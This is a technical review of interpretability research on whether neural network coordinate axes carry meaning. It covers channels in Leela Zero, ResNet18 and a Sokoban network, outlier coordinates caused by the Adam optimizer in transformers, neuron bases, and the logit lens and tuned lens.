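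The symmetry argument establishes which rewritings of a network are harmless, but it can't show that training places recognizable content along the axes, so Godfrey and colleagues tested that on image classifiers. They used network dissection, which compares the regions where a channel is most active with regions that people have labelled with concepts, and counts the channel as interpretable if the overlap is large enough. In a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, rotating the axes reduced the number of interpretable channels. After they removed the ReLU that follows each addition and retrained the network, rotation no longer made a difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this ReLU, rotation increased the number of interpretable channels.

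This is fairly direct evidence that the ReLU on the stream makes the axes meaningful. However, the two networks without it had far fewer interpretable channels in any frame, so the missing ReLU was associated with more than a change of orientation.

The numbering of the channels is still arbitrary. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small classifier to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling of the channels at the join, the combined network lost less than 10% accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. A general linear map did better, so the channels of one copy are not simply a reshuffling of the other's. But reordering and rescaling still matched the two copies fairly well, whereas the nine copies of Pythia-70m differed by what looked like random rotations. A retrained Leela Zero would probably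 have something like channel 166 under another number.

### Turning the network into a true residual network

Many tools for transformers rely on the final state being a sum of layer outputs, which the ReLU prevents. Du restores the sum by absorbing the ReLU into a new layer function g:

ReLU(x + f(x)) = x + g(x), where g(x) = ReLU(x + f(x)) − x.

The computation doesn't change. The entries of x are never negative, and each entry of g(x) is the larger of f(x) and −x. If an entry of x is 0.7 and f adds 0.2, g is also 0.2. If f adds −1.5, the ReLU stops the entry at 0, so g is only −0.7. If the ReLU rarely sets an entry to 0 in this way, g and f are mostly equal, and the network behaves much like an ordinary residual network.

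The formula also shows that the ReLU, which gives each channel a distinct identity, makes channels easy to erase. A layer in Leela Zero can clear an entry by adding any sufficiently large negative number, whatever the entry held before, because the ReLU sets negative results to zero. In a transformer's stream, a layer has to write exactly the negative of what is there. Du found that some of Leela Zero's channels are cleared partway through the network and then take on a new role.

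Persistence therefore has to be checked channel by channel. Du looked at many channels on many boards and had the impression that most persist for many layers at a time, if not throughout the network, but the study gives no count.

### Channel 166 and the moves

The simplest persistent channels hold the positions of each player's stones throughout the network. To find the channels that carry information about moves, Du worked backwards from the weights of the policy head, which is unusually simple. At each point of the board, it combines the 256 channels into two numbers, producing two grids. A linear layer then converts the 722 numbers in these grids into the 362 logits.

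Both grids already looked like the final policy, and the linear layer did little except copy them. Du could therefore use the weights that form the grids to identify which channels matter for choosing a move. Channel 166 made the largest positive contribution to one grid, and channel 24 to the other. Channels with positive weights highlight good moves, and those with negative weights mark illegal ones.

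Channel 166 has to resemble the policy at the last layer, because the head relies on it there. But it also resembles the policy much earlier. At layer 0 it was active only at empty points, where a player can put a stone. That is still far from identifying good moves, but like the policy, it concerns where a player could move.

Du then treated the channel's 361 values as logits and measured their KL divergence from the final policy at each layer. Multiplying logits by a constant changes the probabilities, and a channel has no natural scale, so Du fitted one scaling factor per layer on the 50 boards. To check that the fitting was not responsible for the match, Du repeated the procedure with the average of all 256 channels, and channel 166 compared well with that average. This test is rather easy to pass, since averaging channels with different roles would blur most of the information in them.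 Comparing channel 166 with other individual channels would have better shown how unusual it is.

Du's findings also apply to points on the board. The skip connection adds each entry to the entry for the same point, and information about a point mostly stays there. But convolutions can move it to a neighbouring point, and do so in some channels.

### Passing and winning

Passing is a legal move in Go, but it doesn't correspond to any point on the board. Du found that the network keeps information about passing along the board's top edge. Channel 24 looks like channel 166 moved down by one row. In such channels, information about a point sits one row below it, which leaves the top row free. The policy head computes the logit for passing mainly from that row, and its linear layer moves the other values back up to the correct points.

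The weights show that the unshifted grid also contributes weakly to the pass logit, and that its third row from the bottom contributes most. Du therefore predicted that a position whose best moves lie in that row would make passing more likely. To test this, Du constructed such a position and compared it with three versions that differed only in orientation, which makes no difference under the rules of Go. The network gave all four boards essentially the same policy, except that the probability of passing was two to three times as high on the board with its best moves in the third row from the bottom.

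This is a good test of Du's reading of the weights, because someone looking only at the network's play would have had no reason to expect the difference. But it is a narrow test, because it uses a single artificial position and concerns the output head more than the 40 blocks before it. It remained unclear how the network works out whether passing is a good idea and how the result gets to the top edge.

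The network's estimate of who is winning also concerns the whole board, but it is stored in a stranger way. The value head merges the 256 channels into one grid and computes 256 features from it. Only 55 of these appreciably affect the result, 6 in favour of the player to move and 49 against. Both groups read the grid in checkerboard patterns, offset from each other by one column, so alternate points carry evidence that the player to move is winning or losing.

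Checkerboard patterns are a known by-product of convolutions that skip points and of pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values. Leela Zero has neither, and Du could not explain its patterns. The value estimate also draws on many channels, with no counterpart to channel 166. Even with such a strong preferred basis, the network spreads some information over both channels and points.

### Reading ladders

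The most detailed experiment concerns ladders. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, each of the attacker's moves threatens capture and each of the defender's moves extends the group just enough to avoid it, so the stones form a staircase across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the group. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the group can escape. A player needs to notice the ladder breaker before starting the ladder.

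Many Go programs use separate code to work out ladders, but Leela Zero has to evaluate them from the stones alone. Du generated 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder, and put a breaker on one board of each pair. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

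Du used activation patching to find which parts of the network carry this difference, copying part of the state from a board with a breaker into the run on its partner and measuring the log probability L of the ladder move:

effect = (L_patched − L_no breaker) / (L_breaker − L_no breaker).

An effect of 0% means the replacement made no difference. At 100%, the network treats the ladder as if the breaker were there.

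Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%. Converted back from log probabilities, this effect is a drop in the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next largest effect in the same layers was 15.7%, for channel 244, which lowers the probability only to about 27%. The patch to channel 118 replaced 1,805 numbers, one in every 256 in the five states.

The result is good evidence that most of the information about the breaker passes through one early channel. The privileged basis made that channel easier to find, because Du could try the axes one at a time. If the network's content lay along arbitrary directions, somebody would first have had to find the right direction.

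A reader of the post commented that some patches could have negative effects, in which case the positive ones would add up to more than 100%. The 79.9% therefore doesn't leave exactly 20.1% for the rest of the network. Du did find late layers that worked in the opposite direction, making the network less confident about the ladder move when there was no breaker. These layers may correct for overconfidence, but Du left that open.

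### Early judgement, late effect

Channel 118 responds about as early as it could. Each block has two 3 × 3 convolutions, so information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction. On Du's example board, the breaker was too far away to influence the ladder move in fewer than four layers. By layer 4, the channel looked very different on the boards with and without a breaker.

The judgement takes much longer to reach the policy head. Du measured each layer's direct effect, the part that travels to the output along the skip connections without passing through later layers. Layers before the tenth had essentially none, and the effect generally grew towards the end of the network. So the early layers write something that later layers use, and the later ones change the scores.

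This limits what the logit lens could reveal about ladders. If the early layers' output has no direct effect on the policy head, a readout at layer 4 should show almost no sign of a ladder breaker, even though channel 118 already holds that information, which Du needed patching to find.

After the bottleneck, the route becomes hard to follow. When Du patched single channels at every layer, 104 of the 256 had an effect below 1%. Du takes this as a sign that much of the network plays no part in reading ladders, but the other 152 channels each had an effect of at least 1%. A complete map would cover 10,240 nodes (40 layers of 256 channels), and Du judged that tracing it was neither practical nor very informative.

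How the signal forms is also largely unexplained. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help produce it, spread over 89 channels in layers 0 to 3. Together they recovered an effect of 31.5%, about two-fifths of what patching channel 118 itself achieves.

Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders either. When Du moved one black stone so that the ladder no longer existed, the policy changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. Some other part of the network has to recognize the ladder that makes the breaker matter. The network also uses this channel only for ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found similar early channels for the other directions, which the network has to learn separately.

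Du hoped to learn whether Leela Zero searches through future moves internally. A few channels seemed to simulate the ladder, but patching them had no effect on the judgement. Because the judgement forms by layer 4, Du concluded that the network uses simple heuristics. Forming that early is strong evidence against a long move-by-move simulation, though it doesn't show what the five layers compute instead. Du used only two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders, which fits a heuristic better than a general procedure.

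### Keeping, mixing and overwriting in ResNet18

Leela Zero is an unusually favourable case for channels keeping their meaning, because all 40 blocks have the same number of channels and the same grid. In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) studied a small image classifier that also applies a ReLU after each addition, but whose stream changes shape. Three of its eight blocks halve the height and width of the grid and double the number of channels. In those blocks, the old state has a different shape from the new one, so it goes through a separate convolution before the two are added.

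Longon asked, for each channel in each block, whether the output depends more on what was already in the channel or on what the block adds. For every channel, an optimization procedure generated one image that strongly activates the incoming feature and another that strongly activates the block's own contribution. The mix ratio compares how the channel responds to them after the addition:

mix ratio = response to the incoming feature's image / response to the block's image.

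If the responses are 6 and 2, the ratio is 3, and the channel mostly passes on what it received. A ratio near 1 means the channel responds to both features, and a ratio near 0 means the block has overwritten the old content.

Longon examined seven blocks and found channels that were kept, mixed and overwritten. The three blocks that change the shape of the stream overwrote most channels. Veit, Wilber and Belongie had found that deleting blocks of this kind did more damage than deleting others, which makes sense if these blocks replace much of the stream's content. In most of the other four, the channels were split more evenly among the three outcomes.

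The last block is the exception. It doesn't change the shape of the stream, yet every channel in it had a ratio below 0.25, so each responded more than four times as strongly to the block's image as to the incoming one. This is a problem for the simple claim that a skip connection preserves what a channel stands for. But Longon notes that incoming and added features in this block seem to have become similar, which would make the old ones redundant. A channel could then score as overwritten and still keep roughly the same meaning.

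Mixed channels also show that a channel can partly keep its meaning. In several blocks, Longon found channels where the incoming feature was a small version of a pattern and the block added a larger version, so the sum responded to both. One channel, for example, combined small and large black dots. Such a channel changes by extending its earlier role. Longon thinks the criteria for finding these channels are loose enough to admit false positives.

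Blocks seem to keep a channel's content by writing little to it. In the blocks with a mixture of behaviours, channels that passed on their input had smaller weights in the block's last convolution. How blocks overwrite channels is less clear. If they erased channels by writing negative numbers, as the ReLU would allow, their output should fall when the incoming feature is strong. Longon found this pattern in only one of the three blocks tested.

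The ResNet18 results suggest that the persistence of channels in Leela Zero is a tendency that depends on the architecture and the layer. ResNet18 has only eight blocks to Leela Zero's 40, so each block has to do a much larger share of the computation, which alone may explain some of the overwriting. The two studies also measured different things. Longon scored every channel, one block at a time, using artificial images, while Du followed selected channels through the network on Go boards.

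### Channels that hold plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found persistent channels in a convolutional network for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network is recurrent. It applies the same three layers repeatedly and carries its state from one step of the game to the next, so a channel has to keep its meaning over time. This is easier than in Leela Zero because the weights are reused, so a layer reads channel 13 the same way at every step.

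Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels", which store future moves. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. To test this, they erased what a set of channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not due only to the number of channels erased.

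They could also change the network's next move by editing the channels. In this network, that worked more often than editing along directions that earlier researchers had found by training linear classifiers on the whole state. For box movements, edits to the channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and edits along the trained directions 82.5%. For the player's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The main findings held in four other copies of the network trained from different random starts.

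By contrast, the part of the same network that first processes the image consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear function between or after them. Taufeeque and colleagues treat its channels as having no privileged basis. To interpret its weights, they first had to multiply them by those of the next layer, where nonlinear functions act on each channel separately.

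## Rotated transformers: whether the coordinate axes matter

In large trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than the rest, although in theory no coordinate should be special. Elhage and colleagues (2023) tested possible reasons why these outliers align with the coordinate axes.

### Measuring a preference for axes

Their test model had 200 million parameters and a stream with 1,280 coordinates. They first counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier, and the number grew with depth.

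Because the threshold is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates x_i of one state, with average x̄,

kurtosis = mean of (x_i − x̄)⁴ / (mean of (x_i − x̄)²)².

Suppose a state has 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 alternate between 1 and −1 and the other is 20. The average is close to zero. The mean square is (999 + 400)/1,000, or about 1.40, and the mean fourth power is (999 + 160,000)/1,000, or about 161. The kurtosis is about 161/1.40², or 82. The outlier accounts for 29% of the squared length but over 99% of the sum of the fourth powers.

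Randomly rotating this state would lower its kurtosis to about 3, because the rotated state would point in a random direction. Such a direction is usually chosen by drawing each coordinate independently from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3, and rescaling the result. The rotation would preserve the state's length, but the largest coordinate would typically be about 4. If every feature points in a random direction, a state that is the sum of many features should also have normally distributed coordinates.

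A kurtosis well above 3 is a sign of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out. The features could happen to have normally distributed strengths, as Elhage and colleagues note. Kurtosis also detects only heavy tails. Without its outlier, the state above would consist entirely of 1s and −1s and so be plainly tied to its axes, yet its kurtosis would be 1.

In the 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis averaged over many tokens was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same recorded states, it fell to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails were therefore specific to the coordinate axes.

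### Normalization and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails, because its mean subtraction and learned scales break the residual stream's rotation symmetry. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has a single scale for the whole vector. The modified model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier, which rules out LayerNorm.

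Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that rounding might explain why the coordinate axes matter. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's digits. A network could preserve more digits by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If it relied on this separation, rotating all its weights after training should damage its predictions, because the rotation mixes the coordinates. In a model with RMSNorm, such rotations raised the loss on average, but by a tiny amount compared with the model's test loss of 3.02. Training from a different random start changed the loss much more.

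That experiment tests only a trained network, and rounding might still affect the gradients during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every part of the network rotated its output by the same matrix before adding it to the stream, and applied the inverse to its input from the stream. In the "independent rotations" model, every connection to or from the stream had its own random matrix, so each part worked in different axes.

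Both models trained essentially as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues looked at the shared-rotation model's states after the inverse rotation, just before a feed-forward layer used them, the tails were about as heavy as in the original.

This tests whether rounding caused the outliers. The shared rotation and its inverse cancel, so in exact arithmetic the layers compute the same thing as without them, and only the coordinates of the running total differ. If rounding in that total had caused the outliers, they should have appeared along its axes, but they appeared along the axes of the layers' weights. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong but not quite conclusive evidence against the rounding hypothesis.

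In the model with independent rotations, the states had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers, even when measured along each layer's own axes. A single layer seems able to create a weak preference for its axes, but large outliers form only when many layers share the same axes and reinforce one another. This model's loss was equally good, so a transformer can work without large outliers.

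### How Adam singles out coordinates

Elhage and colleagues were left with one main suspect, the Adam optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights w in proportion to the gradient g of the loss, with a learning rate η:

w ← w − ηg.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, its update is

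w ← w − η m/√v.

Because Adam divides by √v, a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. For two weights with gradients of 1 and 0.1, SGD changes the first ten times as much as the second. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, so its direction differs from SGD's by 39 degrees. If the coordinate system were rotated so that the same gradient lay along one axis, Adam would move in the same direction as SGD. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes.

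Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes breaks the rotational symmetry of the residual stream. Suppose two models start out identical, except that the second model's stream is rotated by Q and its weights are adjusted to match. Their gradients differ by the same rotation, so under SGD the second model remains a rotated copy of the first throughout training. SGD therefore favours no axis unless the starting weights already do. Adam, however, squares each entry of the gradient separately, and squaring the entries of a rotated vector doesn't give the rotated version of the squared entries. The second model therefore stops being a rotated copy of the first, and the axes can influence what the models learn.

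Other researchers later compared the optimizers directly, on a model with only 12 million parameters. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to store at low precision, summarizes the result. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose quickly to over 100, while with SGD it stayed close to zero. However, SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes, so a cleaner test keeps Adam and changes only the axes in which it computes its averages. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) did this with OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient before the averaging, and the outliers almost disappeared. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reached the same conclusion by comparing existing optimizers on models with 130 million parameters. At every batch size, outliers depended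 on whether the optimizer scaled its updates along the weights' own axes, as Adam does, or along rotated ones.

Together these experiments are strong evidence that per-coordinate scaling causes the outliers, which Elhage and colleagues had concluded only provisionally. They don't fully explain why the scaling produces a few huge coordinates rather than, say, a mild preference for all of them. The affected coordinates may still be meaningful. *S2D* treats the extreme sizes as preventable artifacts of the optimizer but argues that the dominant directions in the weights carry meaningful content.

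Adam does benefit from some axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) randomly rotated the space of all of a network's weights and found that Adam then trained the network less well, especially when a rotation mixed weights from different layers. This is compatible with the normal training of the independently rotated model, because Elhage and colleagues changed only how the layers connect to the stream, and Adam still adjusted each weight separately. The axes that help Adam can therefore lie elsewhere in the network.

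### Applying the lens to a rotated model

The design of the independent-rotations model implies that the logit lens doesn't need these special axes. This is an inference, since Elhage and colleagues measured loss and kurtosis, not vocabulary readouts. Each layer's output matrix and the rotation after it combine into a single matrix that an ordinary transformer could have learned. All the layers still add to one stream, and the skip connections carry the total forward without rotating it. The rotation before the output layer combines with W_U in the same way, and the resulting matrix can score the state at any depth. The rotations therefore don't make it harder for the layers to share a basis, although a normal loss doesn't guarantee that they do.

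Oskin built a rotation into the skip path in the middle of a network, so states before and after it are in different coordinates. To use a lens on the earlier states, one would first have to apply the rotation to them.

Outliers can still affect the numbers in a readout. In the 1,000-coordinate example, the large value raises the root mean square from 1 to 1.18, so normalization shrinks everything else by about 15%. The large value itself becomes 20/1.18, or about 17, and each token's score includes that number times the corresponding entry in the token's row of W_U. But both effects would be the same in a rotated copy of the network, where the large component is spread over all 1,000 coordinates.

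### Matching separately trained copies

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m and found no sign that they differ mainly in the order of their coordinates, as they might if Adam aligned most of the stream's content with the axes. The fitted rotation between two copies was a distance of 32.0 from the identity and 29.6 from the closest reordering of the coordinates. That small difference is about what a search over all reorderings would produce for a random rotation.

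This is evidence against widespread alignment, but it is a weak test for a few outliers. Even if ten of the 512 coordinates matched perfectly, the distance to the closest reordering would fall by only about 1%. The rotation can therefore look random even with outliers, as long as most of the content is not aligned with the axes.

To find the rotation, the paper runs two copies on the same text and collects their states as the rows of two matrices, A and B. It then looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

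‖BR − A‖,

the overall distance between the first copy's states and the rotated states of the second. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution, and one batch of text is enough. R has to be orthogonal by construction, so its orthogonality is no evidence that the copies differ by a rotation. The evidence has to come from what R makes possible.

The paper's main test uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The score is 1 if the rewritten states match the originals and 0 if they are no better than always using the average state. An autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m scored between −2.11 and 0.75 on the other copies, depending on the layer. After rotation by R, it scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

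One matrix thus removes most of the mismatch that this test can detect, but the test is not as hard as it looks. In the paper's much smaller model, trained to match brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states also scored 0.94 to 0.98 when passed through the autoencoder. A high score may therefore mean only that R has lined up the overall spread of the states, not each individual concept.

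A stricter test is whether the same dictionary direction becomes active on the same words in both copies. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 without the rotation to 0.25–0.44 with it. The paper's claim that the copies compute the same function in rotated coordinates is a good first approximation, but much of the difference between them remains after rotation. The paper leaves open whether the claim holds for models of 10 billion parameters or more.

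The frame also moves during a single training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, the layer 3 states turned by about half the distance between the states of separate copies, using the same measure. An autoencoder trained on one of these checkpoints failed on the other, with a score of −0.86, but applying R raised the score to 0.73. The logit lens should therefore use W_U from the same checkpoint as the states.

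### Neurons have their own axes

Feed-forward layers do contain axes that the architecture singles out. In symbols, the simplest form of such a layer is

f(x) = W_out σ(W_in x),

where x is the normalized state and σ is the nonlinear function. Each entry of the widened vector is a neuron, and σ singles out the neurons' axes much as the ReLU does for Leela Zero's channels.

The neurons' axes are separate from those of the stream. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting W_in to compensate leaves every neuron's activation unchanged. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. This vector is a column of W_out and can point in any direction. A neuron can therefore have a clear role even if no coordinate of the stream does.

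For years, most interpretability researchers doubted that neurons had clear roles either, because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. In response, researchers trained sparse autoencoders to recover the concepts.

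Several studies from 2026 challenge this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. A neuron's positive and negative activations can have different effects, so Cammarata treats them as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

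In Cammarata's account, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that extend an earlier role as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its inputs had nothing in common.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Cammarata acknowledges this, bases the figure on preliminary audits, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Assuming that roles branch out over training also makes it easier to find some connection between any two inputs, so tests of a description's predictions are more persuasive.

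Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its feed-forward layers are divided into groups of neurons ("experts") and only some groups are active for each token. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Rotating the activations would generally spread a few strong values over many entries, so this sparsity is evidence that the neuron axes are special.

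How sparse the neurons are depends on the model and on what one counts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues used a model in which one expert is always active, and they left that expert untouched. Including it raised the share under their rule from about 8% to 18%. These results make it less likely that anyone could follow a large model's computation neuron by neuron, but they don't show that individual neurons lack clear roles.

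Packing concepts tightly is much more useful in the stream than among the neurons. The largest GPT-2 has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in total, and all of them write to the same 1,600 dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects something like superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition in both would create too much interference. This prediction is based partly on work with toy models. If correct, it would explain how neurons could be readable while stream coordinates are not.

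### What neurons write at different depths

How coherent a neuron looks also depends on whether one examines its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, concentrated on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John", but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream.

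Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They interpreted the outputs with a corrected version of the logit lens, so the figure probably applies best to concepts that a vocabulary can express. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also gave causal evidence that the outputs are useful, by showing that adding neurons' output vectors to the stream could steer models about as well as trained methods.

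In the experiment most relevant to the logit lens, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which Shone and Dunlap describe as writing in an approximately fixed basis, or shared frame. This is more direct evidence for a shared frame than the experiments that delete or swap neighbouring layers, because it tracks particular directions across more layers. It is also compatible with the slow turning that Oskin measured in the earlier layers of small models, since the meaning is only roughly constant, and only across most layers.

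## GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT: where the logit lens fails

If neurons at most depths write in roughly the same basis, the logit lens ought to work on most language models. On several families it works badly. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* announcing a notebook that tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They included GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3 by the research group EleutherAI. The lens extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, so nostalgebraist tried an extended version, which runs the network's last layer on the intermediate state before reading it:

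softmax(W_U norm(h_l + f_last(h_l))).

The extended lens still skips the layers in between, but it keeps any conversion the last layer performs. This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, an excerpt from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need". Even the extended lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

The lens fails in another way on BLOOM 560M, a small version of an open multilingual model, and on Meta's OPT 125M. In more than half of their layers, its top prediction is often the *input* token, sometimes with very high probability. At the word "the", for example, it would predict "the" again, which is almost never a plausible next word.

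The echo may be a fairly accurate readout of the input token's embedding rather than a prediction. If a network uses the same matrix for input and output, the lens will keep returning the input token for as long as its embedding stays in the residual stream. But GPT-2 also shares its matrix, and its input token disappears from the lens's output almost at once, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

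### Bias towards some words

The logit lens can be systematically biased even when its output is readable. Let p(v) be the probability the final layer gives token v, averaged over a large body of text, and let q_l(v) be the same average for the readout at layer l. Belrose and colleagues call the readout unbiased if q_l(v) = p(v) for every token, and measure the bias as KL(p || q_l).

In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even when the last layer was kept. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger.

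This makes it hard to treat the sequence of readouts as a belief that the network updates from layer to layer. Suppose the readout at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 1%, and the final layer gives it 5%. We can then expect the probability of "the" to rise before looking at any particular text. A rational believer would have raised it already, because anyone who expected the rise could make money betting against the earlier estimate. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the lens's trajectory doesn't describe rational updating.

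That conclusion concerns the readout. A network's intermediate states don't need to be calibrated for the output layer before they reach it, because later layers can add the missing probability for "the" every time. Low bias is also a weak requirement, since a readout that returned the average word frequencies for every state would have no bias.

### Drift and outlier coordinates

Belrose and colleagues looked for changes in the frame by comparing the covariance matrices of states at different layers. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies across tokens and which coordinates vary together. For two such matrices, C and D, the similarity measure was

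⟨C, D⟩ / (‖C‖ ‖D‖),

where ⟨C, D⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. This is the ordinary cosine with each matrix treated as one long vector, so the overall size of the states doesn't affect it.

In Pythia 12B, two outlier coordinates appeared at layer 4 and dominated every comparison between layers. With those removed, similarity fell smoothly as layers got farther apart. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which is particularly bad for the logit lens because W_U is fitted to that layer's format.

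The outliers may also make the logit lens fail on their own. If the final normalization and W_U depend on a very large coordinate that an early state lacks, the readout can be poor even if the rest of the state is in the right format.

Drift should produce this smooth decline, but covariance is only indirect evidence of drift. Suppose states at one layer vary only along a first axis, with variance 1, and a later layer adds unrelated content along a second axis, with variance 4. The first axis still means the same thing, but the covariance similarity is only 0.24. Layers that add a lot of new content will therefore look as if they had drifted. This may be why the covariance results support a shared frame less strongly than Shone and Dunlap's experiments with neuron outputs do.

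### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to learn a correction for each layer. The tuned lens is

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)),

where A_l is a square matrix and b_l is an offset. They call the pair a translator. The matrix can turn, stretch or mix directions, and the offset can stand in for whatever the later layers add on average.

In the three-word network, rotating only the middle state to (−0.8, 0.7) made the logit lens give "car". A matrix that reverses the rotation restores (0.7, 0.8), and the readout returns to "dog". If the last layer adds (0.9, −0.1) on every input, training will also produce that offset. Adding it gives (1.6, 0.7), which reads as "cat", the network's final answer.

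Training minimizes the average of

KL(final output || tuned lens output)

over a large sample of text. The network's own weights stay fixed, including the final normalization and W_U, and only the translators change. The target is the network's output distribution rather than the word that actually comes next. With the true word as the target, a translator could earn a better score by learning facts about language that the network itself doesn't know.

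Keeping W_U fixed makes the translators fairly small. For the largest GPT-2, one translator has about 2.6 million parameters, while a new output matrix for one layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues also found that training new output matrices took more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse results.

Each translator starts as the identity map, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps with a small weight decay. Each step uses 262,144 tokens, for a total of about 66 million. Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

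### What the correction gains

On the GPT-Neo excerpt, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions in layers where the extended logit lens had given none. Belrose and colleagues then compared the two lenses on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, using 16.4 million tokens for each model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely words.

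The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across these families, and its results varied less between separately trained models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, it also greatly reduced the bias. In BLOOM 560M, it did better than the logit lens whether or not both used nostalgebraist's extension, which keeps the last layer, so the translator isn't just replacing that layer.

This is strong evidence that the middle layers of models where the logit lens fails contain usable information, and that a fairly simple map makes it readable. The main comparisons use a change of basis and an offset together, so they don't show how much each contributes to the gain.

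The evidence for the matrix is clearer in a network with a known change of frame. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained models whose units work like simple logical operations and found that the middle of the network used a rotated frame. A correction for each layer made the abstract computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier than the raw lens did.

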